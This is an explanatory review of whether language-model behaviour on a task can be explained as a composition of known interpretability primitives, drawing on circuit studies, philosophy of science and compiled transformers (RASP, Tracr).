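# Can a language model's behaviour on a task be explained as a composition of known parts?

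## What it would mean to explain a task from known parts

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which internal components of a neural network produce a given output and how they compute it. Much of this work concerns language models, which take a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and give every token in their vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training sets a model's numerical weights, but nobody writes down the resulting algorithms, so researchers reconstruct them from the weights, the network's internal activations and experiments.

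Researchers studying how language models perform tasks keep finding the same kinds of component. Some continue a sequence that has occurred before, some copy a word from earlier in the text to the output, and some lower the probability of a word that other components are about to repeat. A primitive is a component or operation with one describable function that a model uses in many tasks. A task is a set of prompts with a rule that fixes the correct output, such as completing a sentence with the right one of two names. The question is whether a catalogue of primitives can account for how a model performs a task, or whether each task also uses components and connections of its own.

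### The transformer and the ways to probe it

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that runs to hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. This is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum (leaving out a normalisation step):

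$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's initial vector, and the other terms are the vectors that the two halves of each layer add to it. After the last layer, a matrix converts the resulting vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit has a higher probability.

Since the stream is a sum, a researcher can separate what each component contributed. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. To find how strongly two components are connected, a researcher can multiply the matrix the earlier one uses to write to the stream by the matrix the later one uses to read from it, however many layers lie between them. "Wiring" below means which components read from which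 others on a given task, and how strongly. The weights fix which connections are possible, but how much information passes along them depends on the prompt.

An attention head moves information from earlier token positions to later ones. It computes a query vector at the later position and a key vector at each earlier one, and the match between query and key sets how much weight each earlier position gets. The head then moves a third vector, the value. Researchers can therefore study where a head attends separately from what it moves.

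An MLP block, the other half of a layer, works within a single position. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the vector's original size. MLP blocks hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues nevertheless analysed models without MLP blocks, because they had made much less progress in understanding them. As a result, the catalogue still covers attention heads more fully than MLP blocks.

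Single neurons are hard to use as units of explanation because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore work with features, which are directions or learned units in a model's activations that respond to a describable property. The usual explanation for mixed neurons is superposition, in which a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions by giving the features nearly perpendicular directions. The standard tool for separating them is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Mixed neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, and dictionary methods can return readable features even without superposition.

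A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that a researcher claims produces the model's behaviour on a task. The evidence for such claims comes mostly from two interventions. Ablation removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or replacing it with an average, to see what the model can no longer do. Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another prompt.

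Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, give a clear case of patching. They run a model on a prompt that places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and store the activations. They do the same with a second prompt about other people and countries. Then they replace the activations at "France" with those at the matching country in the second prompt, hold everything else fixed, and query the model about Alice and Bob. In Meta's LLaMA 30b, the answer for Alice changed to the new country's capital, while the answer for Bob stayed the same. The activations at that position therefore carried Alice's country.

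Ablating a head can make it look less important than it is, because later components partly compensate for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* reports this compensation across the whole range of pretraining text and describes it as imperfect and noisy, so a researcher cannot correct for it with a constant.

### Induction, step by step

The best-understood entry in the catalogue is induction, the continuation of a pattern that has already occurred once. Elhage and colleagues worked out how a two-layer transformer without MLP blocks does this. If the text contains token A immediately followed by token B, and A appears again later, the model should predict B.

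1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it and adds information about that earlier token to the stream. The position of B now carries the information that A came just before.
2. In the second layer, the matching head (the induction head proper) forms a query at the second A from the token A itself. It computes its keys from the streams that the previous-token head has already modified. The best match is therefore the position of B, one step after the first A.
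3. The same head moves the value at that position to the second A, where it raises the logit of B.

Without the shifted key, a query for A would match the first A, and copying from there would give A again. A head in an earlier layer must produce the shift, so one-layer models of this design have no heads of this kind and rely on cruder copying.

The group then ran the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Such text looks nothing like the training data, and the model can't rely on grammar or on which words usually go together. The heads still attended to the right positions. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) turned this test into a definition for models of any size. An induction head is any head that, on a repeated random sequence, attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one and raises the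 logit of the token it attends to.

### Copying, suppression and binding

Copying is the simpler operation inside induction, in which a head attends to a token and raises the probability of that same token. For example, "Ralph" is a single token when a space precedes it, but splits into "R" and "alph" after an opening quotation mark. Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend from "R" back to an earlier whole "Ralph" and raise the probability of "alph". By their summary measure, which checks whether a head's matrix tends to map groups of tokens onto themselves, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying to a significant degree. They were less sure whether to count heads in slightly larger models that carry over gender, number or tense from nearby words rather than copying a particular token. Whether those heads count as copying affects the length of the catalogue.

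Suppression works the other way. Given "All's fair in love and", the early parts of a model may predict a repeat of "love". A suppression head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves "war" better placed. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one such head in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and tried to say what it does on ordinary web text in general. They deleted everything the head does except the mechanism they had described, and measured the share of its effect that survived:

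$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

$D$ is the average distance (KL divergence) between the altered model's predictions and the original's, measured first with only the described mechanism kept and then with the head's direct effect on the output removed. The result was 76.9%. This is an unusually full account of a component, and it also brought together heads that earlier studies had named separately, as "negative name movers" on one task and "anti-induction heads" on another. Still, the description leaves out nearly a quarter of the effect of a single head with a single main role. McDougall and colleagues also say they do not know exactly when, or how strongly, suppression occurs in a given context.

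Binding links an attribute to its entity. A model that reads about a green square and a blue circle has to keep green with the square. Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model adds a shared marker, called a binding ID, to both members of a pair. In their notation, the activation for attribute $a$ in the $k$-th pair is $f_A(a) + b_A(k)$, a vector for the attribute's content plus a vector for the pair it belongs to. Entity activations have the same form. If that is right, swapping only the $b_A$ vectors of two attributes should make the model pair each attribute with the other entity. As predicted, the swap reduced calibrated accuracy on the original pairing from 0.99 to 0.00 for one entity and from 1.00 to 0.03 for the other. Swapping the entities' binding vectors as well restored it to 0.97 and 0.99, and using random vectors in place of the binding vectors had almost no effect.

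These vectors also worked when the researchers moved them from one task to another, as one would hope of a primitive. But Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task on which the model used a different mechanism. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) locates a subspace of the activations that encodes the order in which entities and attributes appear, and shows that changing the activations in that subspace changes which attribute the model recalls. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) argues that this positional mechanism is only one of three. A model can also retrieve the answer through the queried entity's identity (the lexical mechanism), or through a pointer that originates from the target word and leads back to it (the reflexive mechanism). "Binding" may then be the name of a job that several parts can do, in which case a catalogue with a single entry for it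 would be too coarse to predict which parts the model uses on a given prompt.

### General parts or a circuit for every task

One view is that models perform tasks by combining a fairly small set of general parts. Olsson and colleagues lean towards this view, reporting that heads they identified by literal copying also appear to take part in much more abstract pattern-matching. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) hope it may be possible to explain large models through a "relatively small number" of task-general building blocks.

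They also name the opposite extreme, in which the model handles every task "idiomatically". A researcher could then still find a correct circuit for each task, but a full set of circuits would be no more useful than the model itself. The number of possible tasks is endless, and on this view explaining one doesn't make the next any easier to explain.

A model could also fall between these extremes. It could use only general parts but connect them in a way specific to each task, or it could do most of a task with general parts and finish it with a part specific to that task. Finding a circuit does not show which of these is true, because circuits could exist in all of them.

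### Four conditions for a successful account

Explaining a model's behaviour on a task as a composition of known parts involves several separate claims. The four conditions below are this reference's own criteria for such an explanation, not an agreed standard in the field.

1. **The parts are listed beforehand.** They are in the catalogue before anyone studies the task. Otherwise a researcher can trace a circuit, give each component in it a name and present the result as a composition of named parts, and no circuit could ever fail the test.
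2. **Each part has the same role in each task.** A head that copies names on one task and does something unrelated on another is a shared piece of hardware, and its description from the first task explains nothing about the second.
3. **The wiring can be predicted from the parts and the prompt.** Someone who knows the primitives and reads the prompt should be able to say which components will feed which, before running the interventions that reveal it.
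4. **Little is left over.** With only the listed parts and the predicted wiring in place, the model should behave almost as it did before.

Researchers measure the fourth condition more often than the others. They call it faithfulness, meaning how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, though they cite no study for that range. Their survey proposes five dimensions for judging interpretability claims, including completeness, stability across random seeds and usefulness to human readers. All five assess one explanation of one behaviour at a time, so an explanation could score well on each without using any catalogue of known parts. Philosophers of science have their own accounts of what it takes to explain a whole by its mechanism, which bear mostly on the second and third conditions.

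### The conditions applied to a repeated sequence

Completing a repeated sequence comes close to meeting all four conditions, at least in small models. Elhage and colleagues developed their account of the induction head on ordinary prose before testing it on random tokens, so the part was already known. The head played the same role in both.

The connections between heads also follow from the account. An induction head can only work if its keys draw on a previous-token head, and the position it attends to depends on where the current token last occurred, which anyone can read off the prompt. When the group measured connections between the two layers, they found that the important ones ran from a single first-layer head into the keys of the induction heads (a software bug affected the published diagram, which they later corrected). As a separate check, they examined the matrices that do the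 matching and the copying. If the account is right, both should tend to map tokens onto themselves, and for all the induction heads they did so to an extreme degree. Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture to change whether and when induction heads could form, and the model's ability to use earlier context shifted accordingly.

Ablating the induction heads in small models greatly reduces in-context learning. But the two-head explanation is not quite complete even there, because some two-layer models also develop a head that looks back more than one token, presumably so that later heads can match longer stretches of text. *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes a stricter test, which swaps in activations from unrelated text wherever the hypothesis being tested implies that the originals are unimportant, then measures how much of the model's predictive performance remains.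 The paper presents its own hypothesis about small models as an initial foray, even though induction heads are the most closely studied primitive.

One reservation is that the evidence that induction heads account for most use of context in large models is mainly correlational, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledge, and Barez and colleagues describe induction in these models as spread over wider groups of interacting features. Another is that Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random sequences, so an explanation of that task almost automatically meets the first two conditions. A task that nobody used to define the part would be a harder test.

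Much of the evidence on such tasks concerns reuse, where the same heads appear in the circuits for two different tasks. Reuse bears only on the second condition, and satisfies it only if the shared heads do the same job in both tasks. For example, a task whose answer is a name in the prompt and a task whose answer is a colour in the prompt could both end with the same copying head, which raises the probability of whatever token it attends to. Whether the answer is right depends on where the head attends, which in turn depends on signals from other components. Those components could be entirely different in the two tasks. Researchers can also compute the overlap between two circuits without any catalogue, from circuits they traced only after choosing the tasks. The overlap counts shared components but does not measure how much of either behaviour they produce.

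## What philosophy of science says about parts and wholes

People studied complicated systems by breaking them into parts long before language models existed. Biochemists traced fermentation to enzymes, neurologists traced lost abilities to damaged regions of the brain, and economists divided the economy into sectors. Philosophers and theorists asked when this approach succeeds, and several of their answers bear on whether a list of parts could ever explain how a model performs a task.

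### When parts can stand alone

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) argued that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions within each part are much stronger than interactions between parts. Over short periods, each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others. Over long periods, the other parts affect it, but only through their aggregate behaviour.

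His example is a building with perfectly insulating outer walls, good insulation between the rooms, and poorly insulating partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, each room reaches a single temperature after a few hours, but the whole building takes several days to do so. Once the cubicles in each room have evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to track the temperature throughout the building.

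A smaller case shows the arithmetic. Take four states in two blocks, with states 1 and 2 in one block and states 3 and 4 in the other. At every step, each state passes 0.495 of what it holds to each state in its own block (itself included) and 0.005 to each state in the other block:

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.495 & 0.495 & 0.005 & 0.005 \\ 0.495 & 0.495 & 0.005 & 0.005 \\ 0.005 & 0.005 & 0.495 & 0.495 \\ 0.005 & 0.005 & 0.495 & 0.495 \end{pmatrix}$$

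If 100 units start in state 1, the four states hold 49.5, 49.5, 0.5 and 0.5 after one step. The states within each block are now equal, and they stay equal. The blocks hold 99 and 1, a difference of 98, and each further step multiplies that difference by 0.98, the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix. (The largest is 1, because the total never changes, and the other two are 0, which is why differences within a block disappear after one step.) Since $0.98^{34} \approx 0.5$, the difference between the blocks takes about 34 steps to halve. We can therefore ignore the other block almost entirely when predicting the next step or two, and we need only the two block totals to predict the next hundred.

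Raising the cross terms to 0.2 and lowering the own-block terms to 0.3 reduces the second eigenvalue to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. After one step the states hold 30, 30, 20 and 20. Each block has settled, but four-fifths of the difference between the blocks has also disappeared, and after three steps less than 1% of it remains. There is no longer a period in which one block has settled and the other hardly matters. The block totals still predict what comes next, but only because the cross terms in this example are all equal. If state 1 fed the other block more than state 2 did, an observer would also need to know how each block's contents were divided between its states. When the blocks interact weakly, that division settles before it can make much difference.

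In *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, Ando and Simon (1961) proved the general result that a nearly decomposable system behaves like a set of independent subsystems combined with an aggregate system that has one variable for each of them. The result also requires each subsystem to have only one significant eigenvalue, as *Formal Basis for Commonsense Abstraction of Dynamic Systems* explains. In the example, each block on its own has the eigenvalues 0.99 and 0, so it meets the requirement.

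A transformer fits this picture only in part. The theorem concerns a system that applies the same rule repeatedly, whereas GPT-2 Small passes each token once through 12 different layers, so there is no long run in which its parts could settle. The idea that does carry over is that the rest of the system needs only a summary of what happens inside a part. The architecture guarantees something like this for attention heads, because other components receive only the vector a head writes to the residual stream. But the room's thermometer gives one number, while a head in GPT-2 Small writes a vector with 64 degrees of freedom. Heads therefore have a clear boundary, but their interactions are not necessarily weak.

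The residual stream is a second complication, because every component of a transformer reads from it. Simon met a similar problem in economics, where the price of a commodity depends mostly on a few other commodities but consumption is linked to nearly every sector, so he had to treat consumption as a special case. He also notes that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong, specific interactions over long distances, which is why he defines parts by how strongly they interact and not by how close together they are. Attention heads in layers 2 and 9 can likewise interact strongly despite being far apart. We therefore have to measure how close a model comes to being decomposable.

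Simon had a reason to expect decomposable systems in nature. He imagines two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. One builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, while the other loses the whole unfinished watch whenever he is interrupted. With a 1% chance of interruption at each part, the second needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. Simon concludes that evolution produces hierarchies of stable parts because other complex forms would take too long to arise. It is doubtful how much of this applies to a neural network, since training adjusts all the weights together in small steps and does not assemble finished pieces.

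He also questions his own evidence. Complex systems without this structure, if any exist, may largely escape our observation and understanding, so the world may look decomposable partly because we overlook the systems that are not. A catalogue of primitives has the same weakness. It contains the parts that were separate enough for someone to find, and the rest of the model could consist of further parts or of nothing separable.

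### Finding parts, and being misled

William Bechtel and Robert Richardson's *Discovering Complexity* (1993) describes how scientists identify a system's parts. They break down what the system does into simpler operations (decomposition) and assign each operation to a component (localisation). Bechtel and Richardson treat both steps as heuristics, which often work but aren't guaranteed to. A researcher who follows them may still end up with a neat list of operations and a component for each, even if the system isn't close to decomposable.

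A milder failure is to stop the analysis too early. One of their historical cases is fermentation. In 1897 Eduard Buchner showed that a yeast extract with no living cells could ferment sugar, and he credited a single enzyme, which he called zymase. Later biochemists found a chain of reactions, each with a different enzyme. Calling one attention head "the binding head" would risk the same mistake, because there is evidence that a model can retrieve a bound attribute by three different mechanisms.

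Heuristics can also fail in the same direction every time. Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, gives the example of models of group selection, in which evolution favours some groups of organisms over others. The models started from genes and individuals, and one of their standard simplifications amounted to assuming that groups did not exist. Group selection then had no significant effect in the models. Wimsatt considers this regularity useful because researchers can learn to predict where a heuristic will fail or to recognise the traces it leaves. Interpretability has its own bias to watch for, since its catalogue is tilted towards attention heads.

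How would anyone notice that a system is more than its parts taken separately? In *Aggregativity* (1997), Wimsatt approaches the problem from the other end, by asking what it would take for a property of the whole to be nothing more than a sum over the parts. He gives four conditions:

- The property stays the same when parts trade places or when equivalent parts replace them.
- It stays the same in kind, and changes only in amount, as parts join or leave the system.
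- It survives taking the system apart and putting it back together in another way.
- The parts contribute linearly, without helping or hindering one another.

Mass meets all four conditions, or nearly so. Most interesting properties fail at least one, and Wimsatt calls any property that does so emergent. Emergence in this sense doesn't prevent us from explaining the whole by its parts, but the explanation has to include how the parts are arranged.

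A transformer's logits can look aggregative when they are not. After a model has processed a prompt, and with the final normalisation held fixed, each logit is a sum of contributions from individual components. The order of addition makes no difference, so a logit seems to be an aggregate of its parts, as mass is. But the contributions depend on one another. An induction head needs its previous-token head, and later components partly compensate for an ablated head. The sum therefore describes a completed run correctly but can badly mispredict the output when a component is removed. Wimsatt warns about this kind of error, in which approximation makes a system look more aggregative than it is.

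### A complete list that explains nothing

Wimsatt borrows a classification of systems from the biologist Richard Levins. In an aggregate system, the properties of the whole are statistics of the parts, such as a mean. In a composed system, such as a circuit, the behaviour depends on how the parts are connected, but an engineer can still specify each part completely by studying it in isolation. In an evolved system, the parts developed together, and it may be hard even to decide what the relevant parts are.

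An electronic oscillator is a composed system. It consists of an inductor, a capacitor, a resistor and a voltage source, none of which oscillates alone. Connect them in a closed series circuit and they do, at a frequency that follows from the parts. With little resistance it is close to

$$f = \frac{1}{2\pi\sqrt{LC}}$$

where $L$ is the inductance and $C$ the capacitance. The same four components lying in a drawer have the same parts list and do nothing. If someone connects only the resistor to the source, the result is a small heater. Full knowledge of each part doesn't decide between these outcomes, but once the wiring is given, nothing mysterious remains.

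*Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), by Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly lead from a starting condition to an end condition. The organisation belongs to the mechanism as much as the entities do. Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) adds a test for whether a component belongs to a mechanism: changing the component should change what the whole does, and setting the whole to work should change the component. In a language model, researchers can test the first condition by ablating or patching a component, and the second by changing the prompt and seeing which components respond. An attention head could meet both conditions even if nobody knew which other components determine where it attends.

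The problem grows as the parts become more elementary. Engineers can build any logic circuit out of NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. An adder and a clock can both consist of NAND gates, so saying that they do explains neither. Similarly, a transformer consists of additions, multiplications and a few nonlinear functions. These operations are known in advance, do the same thing in every task and account for the whole computation. A list of them would therefore meet three of the four conditions set out earlier and fail only the condition on predicting the wiring.

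Simon's remarks on description support the same conclusion. He observes that hierarchic systems usually contain a few kinds of part in many arrangements, so a "restricted alphabet" can describe them. Proteins, for example, are built from only twenty amino acids. Researchers who catalogue a model's primitives hope to describe its behaviour in the same way. In Simon's example, an 8-by-8 array of letters takes 64 symbols to write out but only 35 once the repeated blocks have names. The description is shorter because it records how the blocks repeat. A list of the 16 letters in the array would be shorter still, but it wouldn't contain enough information to reconstruct the array.

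### The microprocessor experiment

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 processor. The Apple I used this chip, and an early Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Another team had photographed the chip and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and their connections accurately enough for a simulation to run the original Atari games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as behaviours.

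For the lesion study, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the system still drew the first frame of each of the three games. It failed on all three games for 1,560 of the lesions, on two for 200, and on only one for 186. About 1,565 lesions had no effect.

Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading to call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors", because the transistors implement simple functions such as adding, and none is specialised for a game. Presumably one game's opening code happens to use an instruction that the other two do not need. Of the 1,946 transistors that mattered to at least one game, 80% mattered to all three. This overlap shows that the games mostly depend on the same transistors, but it does not explain how the chip draws a frame.

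The other methods also produced findings that looked meaningful. Some transistors' switching rates closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although the ones Jonas and Kording examined have no direct connection with it. An algorithm sorted transistors into several types by their connections, though the chip physically has only one type. Summarising all the activity as six signals recovered the chip's clock and read-write line. Those are real variables, but finding them did little to explain how the processor handles information.

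Jonas and Kording also had the chip's complete wiring diagram. It let them simulate the chip perfectly, but it did not give them the description that electrical engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends the contents of registers to an arithmetic unit. The components that do this each contain many transistors. An explanation therefore needs more than parts and their organisation, because the parts also have to be the right size.

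These findings may only partly carry over to language models, whose situation differs in at least two ways. First, the games came as separate programs, so the processor could run Donkey Kong without containing anything about it. A language model's prompt works a little like a program, but its weights also hold what it learned in training, so a component could plausibly serve one task. Second, the lesions were crude: they jammed a transistor for the entire run, the games never got past starting up, and the outcome was yes or no. Jonas and Kording say that lesions would mean far more if they could control exactly which code the chip was running. Interpretability researchers have roughly that control, because they choose the prompt and can patch a single activation.

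Jonas and Kording add that better theories would have been the most obvious help, because they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. This is a reason to have a catalogue of parts to look for in a new task, even if the catalogue turns out to be incomplete.

### Reuse in the brain

Anderson (2010), in *Neural reuse*, argues against anatomical modularity, the view that each mental function has its own small, dedicated piece of brain. He reviewed 1,469 brain-imaging experiments in eleven domains, including vision, language, mathematics and emotion. Each experiment subtracted the activity on a control task, which should remove most of the activity common to all tasks, such as that from looking at a screen. A typical region of the cortex was still active in nine of the eleven domains, and dividing the cortex into nearly 1,000 smaller regions gave the same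 pattern.

Anderson explains this by distinguishing a circuit's low-level "working", which stays much the same, from its many "uses". He argues indirectly that workings are fixed. If local circuits could easily learn to do anything, the brain could keep the circuits for each function close together and need fewer long connections. Yet language, which evolved late, draws on the most widely scattered regions of all the domains he tested. This suggests that it reuses useful circuits that already existed in different parts of the brain. If workings are fixed, domains must differ in how the shared parts work together. Consistent with this, Anderson found that each domain had its own pattern of regions that tend to be active at the same time.

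If he is right, the brain has general parts with task-specific wiring, and a list of those parts would hardly distinguish doing arithmetic from recognising a face. But the evidence is weaker than this conclusion. Even a thousandth of the cortex contains millions of neurons, and two tasks could use different ones. A region active in both tasks may also not perform the same operation in each, as a primitive must, and regions can be active together without exchanging anything. The commentary *Reuse in the brain and elsewhere* (2010) accepts that reuse is common in chemistry, genetics and language as well as in brains, but suggests that it arises from different local constraints in each case. Reuse would then be a set of converging phenomena rather than a fundamental principle, and finding it in brains would be poor evidence for it in transformers.

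### What full access does and does not provide

People often reply to such comparisons that artificial networks are far easier to study. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, write that researchers can measure, replicate and manipulate a model's internal operations precisely and comprehensively, which they cannot do with a brain. This removes much of the neuroscientist's difficulty, because a researcher can record every activation, run the same prompt twice with the same result, and change one component while holding the others fixed. Such experiments could close gaps like those in Anderson's evidence.

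But the microprocessor was just as accessible. It was deterministic, and Jonas and Kording could manipulate the simulation however they liked. Their results still disappointed them, so access alone was not enough.

One obstacle is the number of possible interventions. The chip has 3,510 single transistors to lesion but more than six million pairs. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, and there are about $2 \times 10^{43}$ ways to choose a subset of them for ablation. Researchers can carry out any one of these interventions but only a tiny fraction of the total, so they need some other way to choose which to try. Jonas and Kording make a related point about brains, that the right structure would be reasonably easy to test if someone had a way of hypothesising it. Feng and Steinhardt, for example, used their formula for binding to choose which vectors to swap.

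Access also leaves open what counts as a part. Beckmann and Queloz discuss this problem using a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. They hold that even a feature that responds more strongly to the bridge than to anything else doesn't represent it unless the feature also plays a causal role in what the model does about the bridge. The pixel-tracking transistors would fail this test. The evidence that the feature passes comes from an Anthropic experiment in which researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum and the model claimed to be the bridge. This shows that the feature can drive the output, but that level never occurs in ordinary use, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how much the feature contributes on an ordinary prompt.

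Drawing on the interpretability literature, Beckmann and Queloz also argue that models run several kinds of mechanism in parallel, so that memorised fragments and shallow heuristics persist alongside compact general circuits. They recommend asking which mechanisms carry out a given task within a given model. If two of them can each produce the answer, ablating one may change nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model does not use it. Predicting the wiring would then require both knowing how each mechanism works and having a rule for which of them the model relies on for a particular prompt, and how strongly.

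## Transformers compiled from, or translated back into, known programs

Jonas and Kording could evaluate the methods of neuroscience on a microprocessor because engineers already knew how the chip worked. Researchers can set up the same test for transformers by translating a short program into weights, so that they know the network's algorithm before they study it. They can also try to recover a program from a network trained in the ordinary way. The first approach can show whether a method finds parts that are known to be there, but only the second addresses whether training produces such parts.

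### A programming language for transformers

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), in which every operation corresponds to something a transformer can do. A program starts from two sequences, the input tokens and their indices (positions counted from 0), and builds further sequences of the same length. It does so with three kinds of operation:

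- An elementwise operation computes a new value at each position from values already at that position, for example by adding 1 to every index. It corresponds to an MLP block.
- Select compares a value at each position (the query) with a value at every position (the key) and marks the pairs that meet a condition, such as being equal. The resulting grid of true and false entries corresponds to an attention pattern.
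- Aggregate takes such a grid and a sequence, and gives each position the average of the values it selected. It corresponds to the step in which an attention head moves information.

A select followed by an aggregate therefore makes one attention head. RASP has no loops whose number of repetitions depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Select and aggregate are narrow operations, but the elementwise operations are practically unlimited, because a large enough MLP can approximate almost any function.

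Reversing the string "abc" takes four steps.

1. Compute the length. Every position selects all positions and averages a sequence that has a 1 at index 0 and a 0 elsewhere. The average is 1/3, and an elementwise operation inverts it to give 3. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) follows the same step for a five-token input, where the average is 0.2.
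2. Compute the opposite index, which is the length minus the position's own index minus 1.
3. Select, for each position, the position whose index equals that number.
4. Aggregate the tokens with the resulting grid.

| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | b | c |
| Length | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Opposite index | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Output | c | b | a |

The grid from step 3, with one row for each querying position, is

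$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row selects a single position, so the average in step 4 copies that position's token. The program needs one head for step 1 and another for steps 3 and 4. The second head uses the first head's result, so it must be in a later layer. The first layer's MLP block can do the arithmetic in between, so two layers with one head each are enough.

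### Could run it, or does run it

The program shows that a two-layer transformer can reverse strings. Weiss and colleagues then trained transformers on reversal and seven other tasks to test whether the programs predicted the network size required. The prediction held for reversal. Networks with two layers and one head per layer averaged 99.9% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 23.1% with one layer, and to 41.2% when that layer had two heads.

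A trained transformer can need the same number of layers as a program without using the same algorithm. In a trained reverser, the second-layer head attended exactly as the program specifies, but the first-layer head attended more to the last position than to others, where the program spreads attention evenly. One possible reason is that the last position's index equals the length minus 1, which is all that step 2 needs. If so, the network and the program share one of their two heads.

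On sorting, the trained networks diverged further from the RASP program. The program needs two layers, but one-layer networks reached 99.0% accuracy, and 99.9% with a second head. Their attention was fairly uniform, and Weiss and colleagues infer that they counted the occurrences of each symbol and worked out the sorted order from the counts, which is possible when the alphabet is small.

The group could also train networks to follow a given program. On three of the harder tasks, including sorting, they added a training penalty for attention patterns that differed from the program's. The networks learned patterns similar to the program's and scored above 99%. So a transformer can run these programs and gradient descent can find them, but without the penalty, training may produce a different solution.

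### From program to weights

Weiss and colleagues worked out the layers and heads that a program requires, but not the weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built a compiler, *Tracr*, that also produces the weights. Tracr first turns a program into a graph with one node per operation and lists the values each node can produce, which are finite in number because the vocabulary and input length are limited. It then translates each node separately, using a library of hand-built blocks. An elementwise operation becomes an MLP block that works as a lookup table or approximates a numerical function. A select and its aggregate become an attention head, whose matching scores Tracr multiplies by a large factor so that the selected tokens share nearly all the attention equally. Finally, Tracr arranges the blocks in layers so that each comes after the blocks it depends on, and assembles the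 weight matrices.

Tracr gives each variable in the program its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to those of every other variable and reserved for it in all layers. Because Tracr builds the blocks independently, this arrangement stops one block from overwriting another's results. It also makes the network easy to read. For example, in a program that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", the residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input (which token, which position, and a constant), one records whether the current token is "x", and one holds the answer. For the input "x a c x", a researcher can read the values 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2 in the answer dimension.

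Trained networks are less neatly laid out, so Lindner and colleagues tested what happens when variables have to share dimensions. They inserted a single matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions whenever a layer writes to it and expands it whenever a layer reads from it. They trained only that matrix, to preserve both the final output and each layer's output. The "x"-counting network worked as well with 6 dimensions as with 14.

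In a version with 8 dimensions, the variables that the task requires mostly kept separate directions. The dimensions for the tokens "a", "b" and "c" disappeared, because the program only checks whether a token is "x". The position indicators overlapped, as superposition predicts for features that never occur together. The input dimension for "x" also overlapped with the variable that records whether the current token is "x", presumably because the two carry nearly the same information.

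A compressed sorting network was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the variable that holds each token's target position. The compiled network gives every possible target its own dimension, while the compressed one seems to store the target as a single number. Training had changed the encoding even though they had frozen all the original weights and penalised any departure from the original layer outputs. They describe this as a setback for making compiled networks more realistic, because the program is no longer an exact description of what the network contains.

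An entry in a catalogue of primitives should therefore describe what a part computes and allow for several encodings. A researcher who searched the compressed network for the original encoding of the target position would not find it.

### What a compiled network can test

A compiled network meets three of the four conditions by construction. Its blocks come from an existing library, each does the job the library gives it, and nothing is left over. The exception is again the wiring, which follows exactly from the program, but somebody had to write that program for the task. That reversing a sequence requires computing its length first, for example, could not be worked out just from knowing that RASP has three kinds of operation.

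In practice, compiled networks are used to test interpretability methods. If a method can't find the "x" counter in a network where its location is known, there is little reason to trust it on a language model. Success is weaker evidence, and Lindner and colleagues call such tests a "minimum bar", because a method could work only because compiled weights are tidily laid out and mostly zero.

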